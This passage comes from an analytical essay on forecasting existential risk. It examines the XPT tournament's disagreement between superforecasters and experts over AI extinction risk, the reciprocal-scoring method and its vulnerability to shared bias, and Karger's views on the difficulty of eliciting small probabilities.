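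The paper's second answer to people who doubt long-range forecasting is that society may not need much of it. It suggests treating survival as a series of challenges lasting five to ten years each. Forecasters who update quickly could then guide policy even if they can't see far ahead. The paper cites economic simulations in which policymakers do nearly as well with short-range forecasts, provided they can adjust their decisions when new data arrive.

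This is a good case for employing superforecasters, but it doesn't support the disputed forecast for 2100, because the paper itself advises wariness about very long-run forecasts. The proviso also matters a great deal for AI. If AI's abilities jumped suddenly, as some XPT forecasters feared, even a forecaster who updates promptly could be too late.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is the most original part of the answer. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams. Each forecaster answers a question and also predicts the other team's median forecast. The organisers pay people more the closer their prediction is to the actual median, and can do so within days even if the question is about 2100.

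The danger is that people will agree on a lazy answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win the prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all say zero, or all say 100 million, nobody gains by switching alone, so both answers are stable.

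The solution is to convince them that at least one of them, say Anna, will do the modelling whatever happens, and that anyone who does the modelling will arrive at the same answer. Bob and Charlie then do best by working hard and saying 500 million. This is why the method relies on superforecasters, who have a reputation to protect and expect the same of one another.

The best evidence for this method is Karger's experiment on members of the public, in which paying people to predict superforecasters' answers worked about as well as paying them for being right. The questions were short-run ones, on which superforecasters have a strong record, so people who could predict their answers were predicting something close to the truth. It is unknown whether the method works equally well on questions about the distant future, and the 2022 paper says nobody yet knows how fast the link between superforecasters'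 answers and the truth weakens over longer periods.

### What happens if they share a bias

Bob and Charlie also have to believe that careful people will arrive at the same answer. That is doubtful for AI extinction, since the XPT's superforecasters and AI specialists still disagreed after months of work. Reciprocal scoring would reward a forecaster for giving whichever number the chosen group believes.

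The paper's own model shows how this works. A forecaster who reports f receives a payoff of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The number α measures how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The model assumes that each person's evidence is right on average. Her best guess of the truth is then also her best guess of what the others will say, and the prize doesn't tempt her away from it.

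If everyone's evidence is too low by the same amount, b, and only one forecaster notices, she does best by correcting only α/(α + π) of the error. For example, if the others report 0.4%, she believes 3%, and the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should report 1.05%. A larger prize would push her closer to 0.4%. Forecasters who never noticed the error would report about 0.4% and win the prize.

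Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". One of their precautions is to use large teams, so that information reaches everybody. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9^50). But this is true only if people search independently. When superforecasters first predicted scores on the MATH benchmark, most had apparently not heard of Google's Minerva result, and adding more people who read the same sources wouldn't have helped much.

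None of this lowered the XPT's headline figures, which are participants' own beliefs, for which they were not paid, but it matters for another result. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If predicting others well is a sign of good judgement, this result supports the low estimates and would count against the last step of the selection argument, that those estimates are weak evidence.

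The result could also arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose that people assume others think as they do, and that the tournament scores them by squared distance, as the 2022 paper proposed. Someone who puts the risk of AI extinction at 0% misses the superforecasters' median by 0.38 percentage points and the experts' by 3. Someone who puts it at 20% misses them by 19.6 and 17 points. The second person's total penalty is more than 70 times the first's, because nobody can go far below a median that is already close to zero. Superforecasters may also be better at predicting one another, in which case some of the result would follow from their having given lower estimates.

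In the announcement, FRI says only that it is testing whether skill at predicting others is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The first test of accuracy gives little support for this. If people who predict others well are also more accurate, the more accurate participants should also have given lower risk estimates, but there was no significant correlation between accuracy and risk estimates. In its 2025 account of the resolved questions, FRI concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

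That conclusion doesn't defend the superforecasters. It weakens their case more than the experts' case, because the superforecasters' short-range record was the main reason to prefer their estimates. But it helps the critics less than they might hope, since finding that we can infer little about risk estimates from accuracy is no evidence that the superforecasters' estimates are too low.

### Whom does Karger trust?

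Karger is a superforecaster and was one of Tetlock's early research subjects. He told Rodriguez and Harris that when he began, he didn't understand how different a 5% chance was from a 10% chance, and that making many forecasts helped. His experience is an argument for training forecasters through feedback, but only on questions where feedback is available.

When Rodriguez asked which group deserved more trust, he wouldn't choose. He advised people to test their decisions against both groups' estimates. If the decision stays the same, the disagreement doesn't matter, and if it changes, they should be less sure of it. For example, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk of AI extinction would save about 3 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' estimate and 24 million on the experts', counting only the 8 billion people alive now. Either figure would justify a large budget.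 This is sensible advice about decisions, and it comes close to accepting the last step of the selection argument, because he gives the low estimate no more authority than the high one.

Karger argues that the experts aren't simply more alarmed about everything. They put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at 0.004%, and superforecasters gave almost the same figure. He infers that something more specific divides the two groups on AI and nuclear war. He is probably right, but critics would also expect the groups to agree on natural risks, since asteroid impacts have a historical rate.

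Tetlock thinks the two groups disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about what people will do about it. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The people less worried about AI were more confident that regulation or collective action would keep dangerous systems out of use. In FRI's 2023 project, the sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because people decided against it or the costs were too high. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

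This addresses only part of the third step, the claim that superforecasters carry a habit over to AI. A forecaster can expect rapid technical progress and still assume that institutions will cope with it as they coped with earlier technologies, and that assumption could come from habit as easily as from evidence. Karger also expected the superforecasters to be less accurate than the experts on at least one measure of AI progress, the cost of the largest training run by 2024. The superforecasters predicted $35 million and the experts about $65 million, and he thought both forecasts would prove too low.

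He agrees with several criticisms of the tournament. The experts were a convenience sample, and younger than most people would expect. He would rather have drawn them from a defined population, as surveys of AI researchers do. He also thinks that FRI asked too many questions and gave the debates too little structure. He said some conversations were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

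But he doesn't think more engagement would have changed the result. Anyone can say of any study that people should have thought for longer, and the more focused debate in the 2023 project didn't bring agreement either. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction was already 0.5% when they first answered in private, and the experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. Karger said that either persuasion or the news at the time could have made the experts less worried, and he gave the change little weight. The private answers rule out the explanation that superforecasters talked each other into most of their optimism during the tournament.

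He takes most seriously the criticism that nobody knows how to ask people for very small probabilities. During the interview he asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low.

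But examples don't always help. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list it had shown members of the public, several people chose the new lowest number. Atanasov is leading a large experiment that uses questions with known answers to find out which ways of asking produce accurate responses. Karger admits that going from lightning to AI extinction is a big leap, and suggests working up to it through cases such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. If superforecasters gave accurate small probabilities on questions like these without looking up the answers, critics would find it harder to blame their 0.38% estimate on a general habit of underestimating small risks. Critics could still say that the habit applies only to events with no precedent.
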